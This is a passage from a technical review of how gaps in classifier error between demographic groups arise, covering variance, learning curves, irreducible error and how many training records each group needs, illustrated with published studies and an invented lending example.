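Chen and colleagues tried the procedure on predictions of income, hospital deaths and book ratings. For income they used Adult, a dataset of 32,561 census records, two thirds of them from men. The label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women do. They trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 80% of the records, without the gender column, and tested it on the rest.

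The overall error was 8.5 points higher for men, with a margin of 6.9. The classifier missed a smaller share of high-earning men than of high-earning women (38.8% against 44.8%), but it wrongly labelled a larger share of the other men as high earners (11.1%, against 3.3% of the other women).

They then varied the size of the training set and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The gap in false negative rates fell by 40% between 1,000 and 10,000 records. The fitted curves predict that with unlimited data this gap would be about 4 points, compared with 6 in the single test above, so more of the same records might remove a third of it. The predicted gap in false positive rates is about 8 points, roughly what the classifier already had, so collecting more of the same records would not help reduce it.

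Estimates of irreducible error were consistently higher for men. The most informative estimates came from a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts each person's label from the five most similar people. If very similar people often have different labels, the inputs cannot separate them. This method put irreducible error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women, so the difference would be between 3 and 15 percentage points. Another method, which measures how far apart the positive and negative records lie, put men's irreducible error between 0.1% and 4%. The two ranges for men do not overlap, so at least one is wrong, and the data do not show which.

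The clusters were more useful. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, 12% of the sample, the classifier missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the high-earning men. In all other jobs the rates were 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded inputs explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories could reduce the gap.

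The hospital study used clinical notes on 25,879 adults in intensive care at one Boston hospital. A logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each input, used the 10,000 most frequent words in the first 48 hours of notes to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The five ethnic groups ranged in size from 583 Asian patients to 18,377 White patients. Error was highest for patients recorded as "Other" and lowest for Hispanic patients. The largest group did not have the lowest error, which suggests that group size alone does not explain the differences. Death rates do not fully explain them either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different.

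More training data narrowed some of the differences between groups. To find out where the rest came from, Chen and colleagues used a program to sort the notes into 50 topics by the words they contained. In the cancer topic, the error rate was 12.3% for Hispanic patients and 30.2% for patients in the "Other" group. Adding records did not reliably reduce the error for cancer patients, so they recommended adding inputs such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history.

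The recommendation is reasonable, but the cancer figures need to be checked on new data. Fifty topics and five groups give 250 error rates, and Chen and colleagues picked out the topics where the groups differed most. Only 832 patients in the data set were Hispanic, and a small fraction of them had cancer.

In the book study, Chen and colleagues predicted the star ratings of 13,244 Goodreads reviews from their text. Books by women received 18% of the reviews. The squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted error floors were nearly equal, at 0.0013 for women's books and 0.0011 for men's, so they concluded that more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

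The floors are hard to believe because they would mean that a review's text determines its star rating almost exactly. A second experiment, which is better evidence, held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. So the gap depends on the counts, but equal counts produced a gap in the other direction.

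### How far to trust the variance estimate

Variance is the easiest of the three parts to estimate, because a team can observe it by retraining the classifier. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023) trained 101 classifiers on resampled versions of each training set. For each person in the test set, they computed the chance that two of the classifiers agree, which they call self-consistency. If 81 classifiers predict one label and 20 predict the other, self-consistency is 68%. A value near 50% means the decision depends almost entirely on which training set the developers happened to have.

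In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, about half of the test records had a self-consistency under 70%, and nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 50%. The distributions for the two racial groups were almost identical, so variance was large but contributed little to the gap. In the Adult dataset, predictions were clearly less stable for men than for women.

Cooper and colleagues then replaced the single classifier with a vote among the 101, and made no prediction for people whose self-consistency was under 75%. Most of the gaps in standard benchmark data sets nearly vanished, and the researchers concluded that earlier studies had often mistaken the instability of a few trained models for unfairness. Adult was one of two exceptions, with its gap in false negatives falling from 6.3 to 4.1 points.

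Part of that fall comes from leaving people out. The 4.1-point gap covers only people who received a prediction, and the method abstained far more often for men. The average error on those left out was close to 40%. A second version, which averaged classifiers before deciding whether to abstain, left out fewer people and reduced the gap only to 5.8 points. The gap of the one classifier the lender uses also matters more to an applicant than the expected gap over many training sets.

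Cooper and colleagues' Adult results also seem to contradict the earlier study. They report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, whereas Chen and colleagues found a higher rate for women. The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues divide missed high earners by all high earners in the group, while Cooper and colleagues divide them by everyone in the group. Among men, 38.8% of the 30% who are high earners is 11.6% of all men, which matches Cooper and colleagues' figure.

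Letting several classifiers vote can reduce variance without new data, but its effect on the gap is hard to predict. Ko and D'souza (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that letting several deep neural networks vote improved accuracy much more for minority groups than for the majority. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that such voting improved performance in both groups but more in one, so the gap widened. Cooper and colleagues also found a wider gap after voting, using 244,107 New York mortgage applications from 2017. The false negative rate fell from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for other applicants, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. These results fit the decomposition, since voting helps most where the majority vote is right but many classifiers disagree with it.

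Variance also has more than one definition. Domingos lists several competing decompositions for zero-one loss and prefers to keep the definitions consistent, even though the terms then need multipliers and no longer form a plain sum. Cooper and colleagues measure variance by how often pairs of classifiers disagree, instead of how often classifiers disagree with the majority. A claim that variance causes "half the gap" means little without the definition used.

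### How far to trust the curves

The fitted curve is better at predicting how error will change over the next few thousand records than at estimating the floor. Chen and colleagues showed this using artificial data with known floors. They trained on up to 131,072 records, and the extrapolations from smaller samples missed the floors.

Small measurement errors can change the estimated floor a lot. In the invented example, the smaller group's error is 27.4% with 500 records, 23.5% with 1,000 and 20.7% with 2,000. A curve through those three points has a floor of 14%. If the middle measurement came out half a point too low, the estimated floor would be 18%. If it came out half a point too high, the estimate would be −50%, which is impossible. With a test group of 400 people, the standard error of such rates is about 2 points, much larger than these half-point changes. Averaging over many splits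 and fitting more than three sizes makes the estimate steadier, but it still needs an uncertainty interval before anyone bases a decision on it.

The shape of the curve is an assumption too. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) collected learning curves for 265 data sets, and about 14% of the curves did not follow the usual shape, in which error always falls, but more and more slowly. The share was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, but 27.9% for a simple neural network and 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis. These curves are for whole data sets, and a small group's curve is likely to be noisier. *Slice Tuner* (2020) offers some protection by fitting a curve to each group and refitting it as new records arrive.

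The curve also assumes that the new records come from the same source as the old ones. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding records from other sources can lower accuracy for the worst-off group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive-care patients in 12 American hospitals by training on 1,000 records from one hospital and then adding records from another. For Black patients, the best choice of additional hospital raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. They found no significant relationship between the increase in a group's share and the change in its accuracy.

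Some of that volatility must be chance. The tests used 400 records at a time, and in one hospital where almost every addition seemed to worsen results for patients recorded as "Other", only about 20 of the 400 were in that group. Still, a team that plans to fill a shortage with another institution's records cannot predict the benefit from its own learning curve.

### How far to trust the irreducible error and the model bias

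Irreducible error is the hardest part to estimate. Without assumptions about the data, no method guarantees how quickly its estimate approaches the truth. This makes model bias hard to estimate too, because a team calculates it by subtracting irreducible error from the floor. A team can check for model bias by fitting curves for a second, more flexible type of model. If the smaller group's floor drops, at least that much of it was model bias.

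Recent work has made the most progress where soft labels exist. A soft label gives the probability p that a record is positive, such as 0.7, instead of a yes or no. The irreducible error is the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p, which a team can compute without the inputs. If the soft labels are exact, 400 of them give an estimate within 3.4 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and 2,000 give one within 1.5 points.

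Exact soft labels are rare, and *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) examines two substitutes. One is to ask several people to label each record and use the share of positive votes. On average, this makes the irreducible error look too low. If a record has a 50% chance of being positive, its irreducible error is 50%, but the estimate from three votes averages 25% because sometimes all three people agree by chance. The paper proves that this underestimate shrinks quickly as votes are added if most records are clear cases. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, it puts the underestimate at no more than 0.3 percentage points, compared with a limit of 56 under earlier theory. In a comparison of groups, each group should have the same number of votes per record, or the group with fewer votes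 will look more predictable than it is.

The voters must also see what the original labellers saw. In one image collection, people voted on shrunken versions of pictures that had originally been labelled at full size. The resulting estimate of irreducible error was too high, since an existing classifier had a lower error.

The other substitute is a model's own scores after calibration, which adjusts them so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positive. Ushio and colleagues show that calibration alone is not enough. A model that gave everyone in the invented smaller group a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated, and the estimated irreducible error would be 30%, however informative the inputs were. They prove that isotonic calibration, which fits a rising step function to the scores, gives the right answer with enough data if the scores already rank people correctly.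 This is probably the best available method for outcomes such as loan repayment, where nobody can vote on the label, but the model may not rank people correctly.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the lowest overall error that any classifier can reach while keeping the gap between groups under a chosen limit. The best such classifier uses a different cut-off for each group. If the limit is on the gap in approval rates, the cut-off moves from 0.5 by λ/(2 × group share), upwards for the group with more approvals and downwards for the other. λ sets the size of the correction, and the method searches for the value that just meets the limit. With group shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 0.04, the cut-offs are 0.525 and 0.40. The smaller group's cut-off moves four times as far because changing its approval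 rate by one percentage point affects a quarter as many people.

On the Adult dataset, Sharma and colleagues used soft labels from a logistic regression, and no competing method achieved a lower error than their estimate at the same gap. An accurate estimate must pass this check, but one that was much too low would pass it too. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly divides unfairness into a part inherent in the data distribution and a part caused by the developers' choice of model. In its experiments with known distributions, the best existing fairness methods came close to the theoretical limit, so further improvement would have to come mainly from better data.

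Finding clusters does not require an estimate of irreducible error, so clusters are often the most practical guide to which inputs are missing. However, the largest gap found may be partly due to chance. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 clusters found by an algorithm. The clusters' positive rates ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, which may account for some of the spread in accuracy. If a cluster's gap also appears in a separate part of the test data, the team should collect a candidate input for a small sample from that cluster before paying to collect it for everyone.

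## How many records each group needs

When the decomposition attributes part of a gap to variance, the usual advice is to collect more records from the group with the higher error. Whether that helps depends on which of three faults the sample has. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) defines two of them. Sample size bias is the gap of a classifier trained on a given number of records minus the gap it would have with unlimited records. Underrepresentation bias is the gap with the training set's actual group shares minus the gap if those shares matched the population. The third fault is misleading selection, where the people in the records differ from the rest of their group.

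The invented lender could have any of these faults. Suppose the smaller group makes up 20% of its applicants.

- With 160 records from the larger group and 40 from the smaller, the shares are right but there are too few records overall. At a repayment rate of 30%, the smaller group has 12 repayers.
- With 9,900 records and 100, there are plenty overall, but the smaller group's share is 1% instead of 20%.
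- With 8,000 records and 2,000, both numbers look fine. But if loan officers used to approve people from the smaller group only when they had a guarantor, the 2,000 reveal little about applicants without one, and another 2,000 collected the same way would not help.

### Why a small share is sometimes harmless

If inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in both groups, any classifier f that ignores group membership has the same error in both. Its error in group a is P(f(X) ≠ Y | A = a), which depends only on f and on the joint distribution of inputs and labels in that group.

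When two groups have the same distribution of inputs and labels, any classifier has the same expected error rate on both, whether the smaller group supplies 20% of the training records, 1% or none. Any gap that a team measures between them comes from chance in the test set. A small share of the training records can therefore put a group at a disadvantage only if the groups' distributions differ.

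The condition that the classifier ignores group matters too. If group is one of the inputs, the algorithm can fit a separate adjustment for the smaller group, and with few records it will fit some chance patterns in the sample. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, found that error for groups with small shares could rise more steeply when the inputs included group membership. They suggest this was likely because the algorithm had too few records to learn the group-specific parts of the model. The group column helped the invented low-income applicants because their chance of repayment really was different, but the classifier would still need enough of their records to learn that difference.

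### The allocation law

The learning curves in the previous section used only a group's own records. Rolf and colleagues add a term for everybody's records. Their formula for the expected loss (the average error) in group g is

loss_g ≈ σ_g²·n_g^(−p) + τ_g²·n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from group g and n is the total. The first term covers what the algorithm can learn only from group g's records, and the second covers what it can learn from any group's records. δ_g is the error that remains however many records are added. If a team trains a separate classifier for each group, τ is zero. If group is irrelevant to prediction and the model reflects that, σ is zero, which is the harmless case above.

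Most cases lie between these two. Rolf and colleagues work out an example with a linear model in which both groups share the weights on d inputs but have different baselines. If the group has n_g of the n records, its expected squared error is the noise variance times 1 + 1/n_g + (roughly) d/n. With 10,000 records and 20 inputs, the shared weights add about 0.2% to the error. The group's own baseline adds 0.05% if the group has 2,000 records and 1% if it has 100. The baseline adds more error than the shared weights only when the group has fewer than about 500 records.

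Suppose both of the invented lender's groups have an error floor of 10%, with σ² = 1, τ² = 2 and both exponents equal to ½. The overall error is the average of the two groups' errors, weighted by their shares of applicants, 80% and 20%.

| Records: larger / smaller group (invented) | Error, larger | Error, smaller | Gap in points | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 13.12% | 14.24% | 1.12 | 13.34% |
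| 14,000 / 2,000 | 12.43% | 13.82% | 1.39 | 12.70% |
| 8,000 / 8,000 | 12.70% | 12.70% | 0 | 12.70% |
| 7,160 / 2,840 | 13.18% | 13.88% | 0.69 | 13.32% |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 13.41% | 13.41% | 0 | 13.41% |
| 2,000 / 2,000 | 15.40% | 15.40% | 0 | 15.40% |

Adding 6,000 records from the larger group also lowers the smaller group's error, an effect the simpler curve could not show, but the gap still widens. Cutting the larger group to 2,000 records still closes the gap, but now it also raises the smaller group's error.

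The fourth row shows the split of 10,000 records that minimises overall error. Rolf and colleagues prove that the best share for a group is proportional to (γ_g·σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the population. For this lender, the smaller group's best share is 28%, well above its 20% share of applicants. At the original split, leaving aside the shared term, one more record from the smaller group lowers overall error twice as much as one more from the larger group, because the smaller group's error is still falling steeply enough to outweigh its small share of applicants.

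If the smaller group is easy to learn, the best allocation can undersample it. With an exponent of ½, its best share of the records drops below 20% once its σ² is less than half the larger group's.

In this example the split hardly affects overall error, which is 13.34% at the original shares, 13.32% at the optimum and 13.41% with equal counts. Rolf and colleagues found much the same on five real data sets, where they fixed the size of the training set and varied the split from all of one group to all of the other. Overall loss was nearly flat across the middle of the range and rose sharply only towards the extremes, while the losses of individual groups could change considerably. On one set of photographs, the sharp rise came when a group supplied less than 10% or more than 80% of the records, and on skin images when one group supplied less than 20%. A team that can choose its split may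 therefore be able to narrow a gap between groups with little increase in overall error.

Using the law to plan data collection is harder. Rolf and colleagues tested this on Goodreads reviews of history and fantasy books. They fitted the curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then chose the split of a new training set that should minimise the loss for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, this split did better on average than equal counts or population shares, without raising the overall loss.

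But the recommended split depended heavily on the pilot sample. Across pilot samples, the share recommended for one genre ranged from almost zero to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for a set of 40,000. According to the paper, many different parameter values fit the same data. The fitted curves can show whether a group's own count matters at all, but they are a poor guide to how many records to collect.

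### Groups whose labels are noisier

Equal counts give equal errors only if both groups are equally hard to learn. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, work out what happens otherwise in a simple case. Each person has one input x, such as a credit score, and the label is positive if x plus a random disturbance reaches a cut-off. The cut-off and the standard deviation σ of the disturbance can both differ between groups. The expected gap is

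√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

Each half of the formula is the average distance between the mean of n noisy measurements and the true value. The gap is zero when n₀ = (σ₀²/σ₁²)·n₁, so a group with twice the standard deviation needs four times the records. If the smaller group in the invented example had twice the larger group's standard deviation, the lender would need 32,000 records from it to match the larger group's 8,000. If the lender could collect only 10,000 records in total, it would need 8,000 from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger.

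The ratio equalises only the error that comes from misplacing the cut-off, so any difference in irreducible error between the groups remains.

The factor of four also depends on how quickly error falls as records are added. If each group's avoidable error is C/n^p, where n is its number of records, a group with twice the C needs 2^(1/p) times as many records to match the other group, which is 4 times for p = ½ and 32 times for p = 0.2. In the fits by Rolf and colleagues, the exponent for a group's own count ranged from 0.02 to 0.54. At the low end, no realistic number of records would make the groups' avoidable errors equal.

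### Experiments in which more records did not help

Several studies have found that a group's count matters less than this theory suggests, or that it matters in the wrong direction.

Zhioua and colleagues trained classifiers on samples of increasing size (10 to 2,000 records for COMPAS), with 30 samples at each size. They also made versions of their data sets in which 90% of one group and 10% of the other had positive labels. On these, small training sets generally gave smaller gaps between the groups than large ones. The size of the training set changed the gap by up to 38 points. When both groups had a positive rate of 50%, training set size made almost no difference to the gap.

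They then fixed the total at 1,000 records and varied each group's share. With very different positive rates, the gap was smallest when one group had almost no records. With equal positive rates, the gap was largest when one group had almost no records, as most people would expect.

In a third experiment, on Dutch census data, they kept 100 men in the training set and raised the number of women from 2 to 100, drawing 50 random samples at each size. The gap grew on every measure except AUROC as they added women. It also grew when they kept 100 women and added men.

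Zhioua and colleagues point out that their classifiers relied more on the sex column as the sample grew. This can widen the gap in true positive rates between groups. In an invented example, 60% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group repay at a certain income. A lender with only two records from the smaller group will apply the larger group's rule and approve everyone at that income. With 2,000 records from the smaller group and the group column, the classifier learns that most of that group default at that income and rejects all of its applicants there. Its error for the smaller group at that income falls from 60% to 40%, but its true positive rate falls from 100% to 0%.

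In this example, the small sample hid the gap by making the classifier less accurate for the smaller group. This is a reason to be suspicious of a small gap when a classifier was trained on little data. The example doesn't show that more data made the classifier worse, though a team that watches only the true positive rate could easily conclude that.

The gap did shrink when Zhioua and colleagues added only women with positive labels. But selecting records this way is misleading, because the women in the training set no longer resemble women in the population. A lender also couldn't do this with new applicants, because it doesn't know who will repay.

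Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deleted 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the historically disadvantaged group's training records and left the test set unchanged. They repeated each run ten times. The table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, with an asterisk where it differed significantly from the gap with nothing removed. The last column is the AUROC of a separate model that predicts group membership from the other inputs (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

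| Data set and grouping | Gap, none removed | Gap, 80% removed | Gap, all removed | AUROC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 3 | 6* | 0.998 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 37 | 29* | 0.989 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 33 | 30 | 28 | 0.985 |
| Adult, gender | 8 | 9 | 21* | 0.935 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0.895 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0.794 |
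| COMPAS, ethnicity | 17 | 16 | 16 | 0.694 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.682 |

Only three of the eight gaps changed significantly when the whole group was missing, and one of those shrank. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises underrepresentation in training data.

Some of these rows are weak evidence. In the German credit data, the gap varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 13 points with nothing removed) that the experiment could have missed a change of about 10 points in either direction. Deleting a group also shrinks the whole training set, so the experiment mixes the effects of losing that group and having less data overall. This matters most for the chest X-rays, because women supplied nearly half the images.

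In the Adult rows, a classifier trained without unmarried people could not learn that only about 7% of them earn more than $50,000, against 45% of married people, and the gap narrowed. Zhioua and colleagues found the same pattern. Deleting the women widened the gap. One likely reason is that the classifier then has no examples of the category "wife" and cannot learn that many wives belong to high-earning households.

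Ceccon and colleagues do not want their results used as an excuse for neglecting inclusion. They recommend that teams with few good records from a group reserve them for testing, where they are often more useful than in training. A lender whose test set has only 80 repayers from the smaller group has good reason to follow this advice.

Equalising the counts also failed to remove the differences in error between white and Black patients in a hospital study. In *(Un)fairness in Post-operative Complication Prediction Models*, Tripathi, Fritz and colleagues (2020) used the records of 52,499 surgical patients, including 39,838 white and 10,207 Black patients, to predict death within 30 days and acute kidney injury. When they cut the white group to the size of the Black group and retrained, several of the differences got worse. The share of missed cases fell for Black patients but rose for white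 patients. Training a separate classifier for each group narrowed the differences somewhat.

Going by the death rates in the study, the cut reduced the number of white patients in the data who died from about 1,350 to about 350, which left far fewer cases from which a classifier could learn to recognise risk. The racial differences were also mostly small, with no meaningful ones for kidney injury, so equal counts had little to correct. One of the clearest gaps in the study was between women and men. Every classifier missed a much larger share of kidney injuries in women, but the data contained 26,206 women and 25,897 men, so a shortage of women's records cannot explain the gap.

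### Predicting when the share matters

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation for these mixed results in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the last layer uses those numbers to make the prediction. They hypothesize that a group's share of the training data matters more when the two groups' representations are more separate. If the network produces similar representations for X-rays of sick women and sick men, a rule learned from men will work for women too.

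The researchers trained a classifier on a random part of the data, then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. The data were coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They divided the records in the last three in up to ten ways, for example by sex, age or type of scanner. The sensitivity of a grouping is the slope of the line that relates a group's accuracy or loss to its share.

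In a controlled test, a classifier had to tell even digits from odd ones. Its accuracy on red or green digits hardly depended on how many of that colour it had seen, but its accuracy on digits below five or on higher digits dropped sharply when that group's share of the training data fell. The groups had the same positive rate, starting accuracy and share of the original data, so none of these could explain the difference.

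In experiments that retrained the whole network on the real data, raising a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% increased its balanced accuracy by about 13 points when skin images were grouped by source and about 9 points when comments were grouped by whether they mentioned sexual orientation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The increase was 3 points when chest X-rays were grouped by angle and 0.4 points when they were grouped by the patient's sex. Random splits, for which the true effect is zero, gave slopes of up to 1 point in either direction.

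None of three common explanations consistently predicted these differences: how rare a group was in the original data, how poorly the classifier did on it at first, and how unbalanced its labels were. The last two predicted them well for the comments (correlations of 0.93 and −0.95) but not for the skin images.

Alloula and colleagues measure separation as the total variation distance between the groups' representations among records with the same label. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They state a theorem for two classifiers that share a representation but have last layers trained on data with different group shares. If the distance is at most ε for both labels, the classifiers' accuracies on a group differ by at most 2ε plus the difference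 in their overall accuracy.

The theorem also requires the groups to have the same positive rate in the test set. In an invented counterexample without this condition, two equally large groups have positive rates of 90% and 10% and identical representations for each label, so ε is zero. One classifier correctly classifies 90% of positives and 50% of negatives, and another correctly classifies 50% of positives and 90% of negatives. Both have an overall accuracy of 70%, but their accuracies on the mostly positive group are 86% and 54%.

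This can happen in practice because changing the group shares changes the proportion of positives in the training data, which moves the cut-off. The bound does hold for balanced accuracy, which Alloula and colleagues also report.

Even then, the bound is too loose to give useful numbers. The measured distance between low and high digits was 0.17, at which the bound allows a change of 34 points. Random groupings of the digits were roughly half that distance apart, because small samples inflate the estimate. The correlation between separation and sensitivity is better evidence. When whole networks were retrained or trained from scratch, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 depending on the data set, though each correlation was calculated from only 5 to 10 groupings.

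Alloula and colleagues also tried to show that separation causes sensitivity. Adding a penalty for separation during the original training reduced separation by about 13%, and the slope of accuracy fell from 0.01 to 0.00. The drop in slope fits their claim, but the slope was tiny to begin with.

A more practical test used two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The measured distances suggested that balancing the retraining data by X-ray procedure or angle would matter more than balancing by gender or race. Balancing by procedure or angle raised the groups' average accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

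The hypothesis fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues reasonably well. The last column of their table measures how well the inputs reveal the group, which is a rough stand-in for separation. All three significant changes are among the four groupings with the highest values in that column. Across the eight groupings, the rank correlation between that column and the absolute size of the change is about 0.8.

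This also fits the hospital study. When Tripathi and colleagues tried to match each patient with a similar patient from the other group, they found no match for 69% of women but only 2.8% of Black patients. The inputs of Black and white patients overlapped almost completely, so changing the number of white patients should not have affected the racial gap much. In Zhioua and colleagues' experiments, where the sex column separated the groups perfectly, group sizes mattered a great deal.

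Separation indicates whether a classifier can learn a group's own pattern from additional records, but not whether learning it will narrow or widen the gap between groups. That depends on the pattern and on the measure. If the group's recorded positive rate is lower, a classifier that learns the pattern will often approve fewer of its members.

Separate inputs are not enough either. The X-rays in the table reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, but patients' sex hardly mattered in the other X-ray collection, where the classifier had already learned from both sexes and its last layer held little information about sex. A team that uses a general-purpose model should therefore measure separation in the model it will retrain.

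A direct experiment is easier for a lender with a simple model. The lender can draw training sets of 2,000 records from its existing data, vary the smaller group's share from 0% to 100%, and plot each group's true positive rate and overall error. If the smaller group's lines are flat, increasing its share is unlikely to help.

Borza and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Adult and found that the shares had little effect except at 0% and 100%. More complex models, with more and deeper decision trees, generally narrowed the gaps whatever the shares were and tended to improve overall accuracy, so part of the gap was model bias.

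### When new records come from the wrong places

All these experiments add records drawn at random from one data set. Real collection usually goes through hospitals, branches or schools, and people at different sites differ in more ways than which group they belong to. Borza and colleagues compared random sampling with sampling by hospital on 48,612 intensive-care records. When they drew patients at random from the whole collection, raising a group's share improved the results for that group or at least did not harm them. When they reached the same shares by choosing which hospitals to sample, raising an ethnic or gender group's share above its level in the test set made the results worse for every group. The choice of sampling algorithm made little difference, so they attribute the harm to collecting by site.

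Rolf and colleagues found a case where removing records improved a classifier. A public collection of skin images combines several studies, and one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images (44%), all of them benign. Leaving out that study's images raised the AUROC on the other studies' images from 0.890 to 0.905. This result contradicts the allocation law's assumption that extra records from any group lower the error.

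A team can look for misleading selection by training a model to tell its training records from recent unlabelled cases in the same group. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model found no difference in the recorded inputs. A high AUROC means the training records differ from the cases the classifier will be used on, and the inputs the model relies on most show where. For the lender whose officers wanted guarantors, the guarantor column would stand out. The test cannot show whether applicants without a guarantor would have repaid, because the lender never gave them loans. The lender would have to approve some of them to find out.

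## Inputs that vary more in one group than in another

A lender's classifier can still make more errors for one group when the lender has 8,000 good records from each, because the inputs may vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose the standard deviation of recorded income is $10,000 in the larger group and $12,000 in the smaller. Incomes in the smaller group may really vary more, for example because many members do seasonal work. More of its members may also have estimated their income from memory, which adds measurement error. Another possible cause is a difference in scale, if the branch that serves the smaller group records income before tax and other branches record it after tax. X-ray images have the same problem when one clinic's machine produces brighter pictures than another's.

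The learning algorithm receives only the recorded numbers, so it responds the same way whatever causes the extra variation. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (Ding, Xi and Akoglu, 2024) makes this point about real spread and measurement error. The lender still needs to know the cause, because more records help with real spread, better measurement helps with measurement error, and common units remove a difference in scale.

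### Measuring each kind of variability by group

The lender can compute an input's standard deviation in each group, separately for positive and negative labels. To find out how much of the variation is measurement error, it can measure the input twice for a sample of people. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the error is half the variance of the difference between the two measurements.

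| Invented incomes, in thousands of dollars | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of recorded income | 10 | 12 |
| Variance of recorded income | 100 | 144 |
| Variance of the difference between two measurements | 18 | 106 |
| Variance of the error (half the line above) | 9 | 53 |
| Variance of real income | 91 | 91 |

In this example, real incomes vary equally in both groups, and measurement error accounts for the whole difference. The method fails if both measurements contain the same mistake, for example when two clerks read the same outdated payslip.

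A change of scale multiplies the average and the standard deviation by the same factor. If recorded incomes averaged $50,000 in one group and $60,000 in the other, with standard deviations of $10,000 and $12,000, the standard deviation would be 20% of the average in both groups. The difference could then come from scale, so the lender should ask how each branch records income. Standardising the whole data set does not remove such a difference, because it applies one factor to everybody.

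With many inputs, a list of standard deviations leaves out how the inputs vary together. In *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead use the spectrum, which is the set of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (the variance of every input and the covariance of every pair). Each eigenvalue is the variance along one direction in the data. For a neural network, they compute the spectrum of its internal representation. They avoid training images that the network already classifies perfectly, because training pulls their representations together and makes the spread look too small.

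Input variability is hard to estimate for a small group. A covariance matrix for 200 inputs has 20,100 distinct entries, and if a group has fewer records than inputs, some eigenvalues of the estimated matrix are zero whatever the true spread. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) name this difficulty as a practical obstacle to applying their theory.

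An easier check is the standard deviation of the classifier's scores in each group, which is a single number and covers only the variation that affects predictions. Kaushik and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier and bell-shaped data, the error rate for one label depends on the distance between that label's average score and the cut-off, divided by the standard deviation of its scores. If repayers in both groups score 1 unit above the cut-off on average, the classifier misses 2% of them in a group where the standard deviation is 0.5 and 16% where it is 1.

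### Building the teacher-mixture model

To see what spread does on its own, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues turn to their teacher-mixture model. They build its data and classifier like this:

1. Choose the number of inputs d and the number of records n. Their ratio α = n/d describes how plentiful the data are.
2. Assign each record to group + with probability ρ, the group share, and otherwise to group −.
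3. Draw a random offset vector v. Draw the inputs of group + from a bell-shaped cloud centred at v/√d, and those of group − from a cloud centred at −v/√d. The variance of each input is Δ₊ in one group and Δ₋ in the other. Dividing by √d makes the clouds overlap heavily.
4. Give each group its teacher rule, which consists of a weight for every input and a threshold b. A record is positive if the weighted sum of its inputs plus b is above zero. The similarity q of the two rules is 1 if they have the same weights and 0 if the weights are unrelated.
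5. Train one linear classifier on all the records, without the group column.

The number m measures how closely a rule lines up with the offset. If m is positive, members of group + tend to have positive labels and members of group − negative ones, a tendency called the group-label correlation.

When n and d are very large and α is fixed, a set of equations gives each group's accuracy without any training runs. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations matched the results.

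They report the gap as "disparate impact", defined as the accuracy in group + divided by the accuracy in group −, and use the American 80% rule as a limit. Elsewhere the term usually compares the shares of two groups that receive a favourable decision, and the 80% rule applies to those shares. Accuracies of 72% and 90% just meet the limit of 0.8, although the error rates are 28% and 10%.

### How spread changes the positive rate

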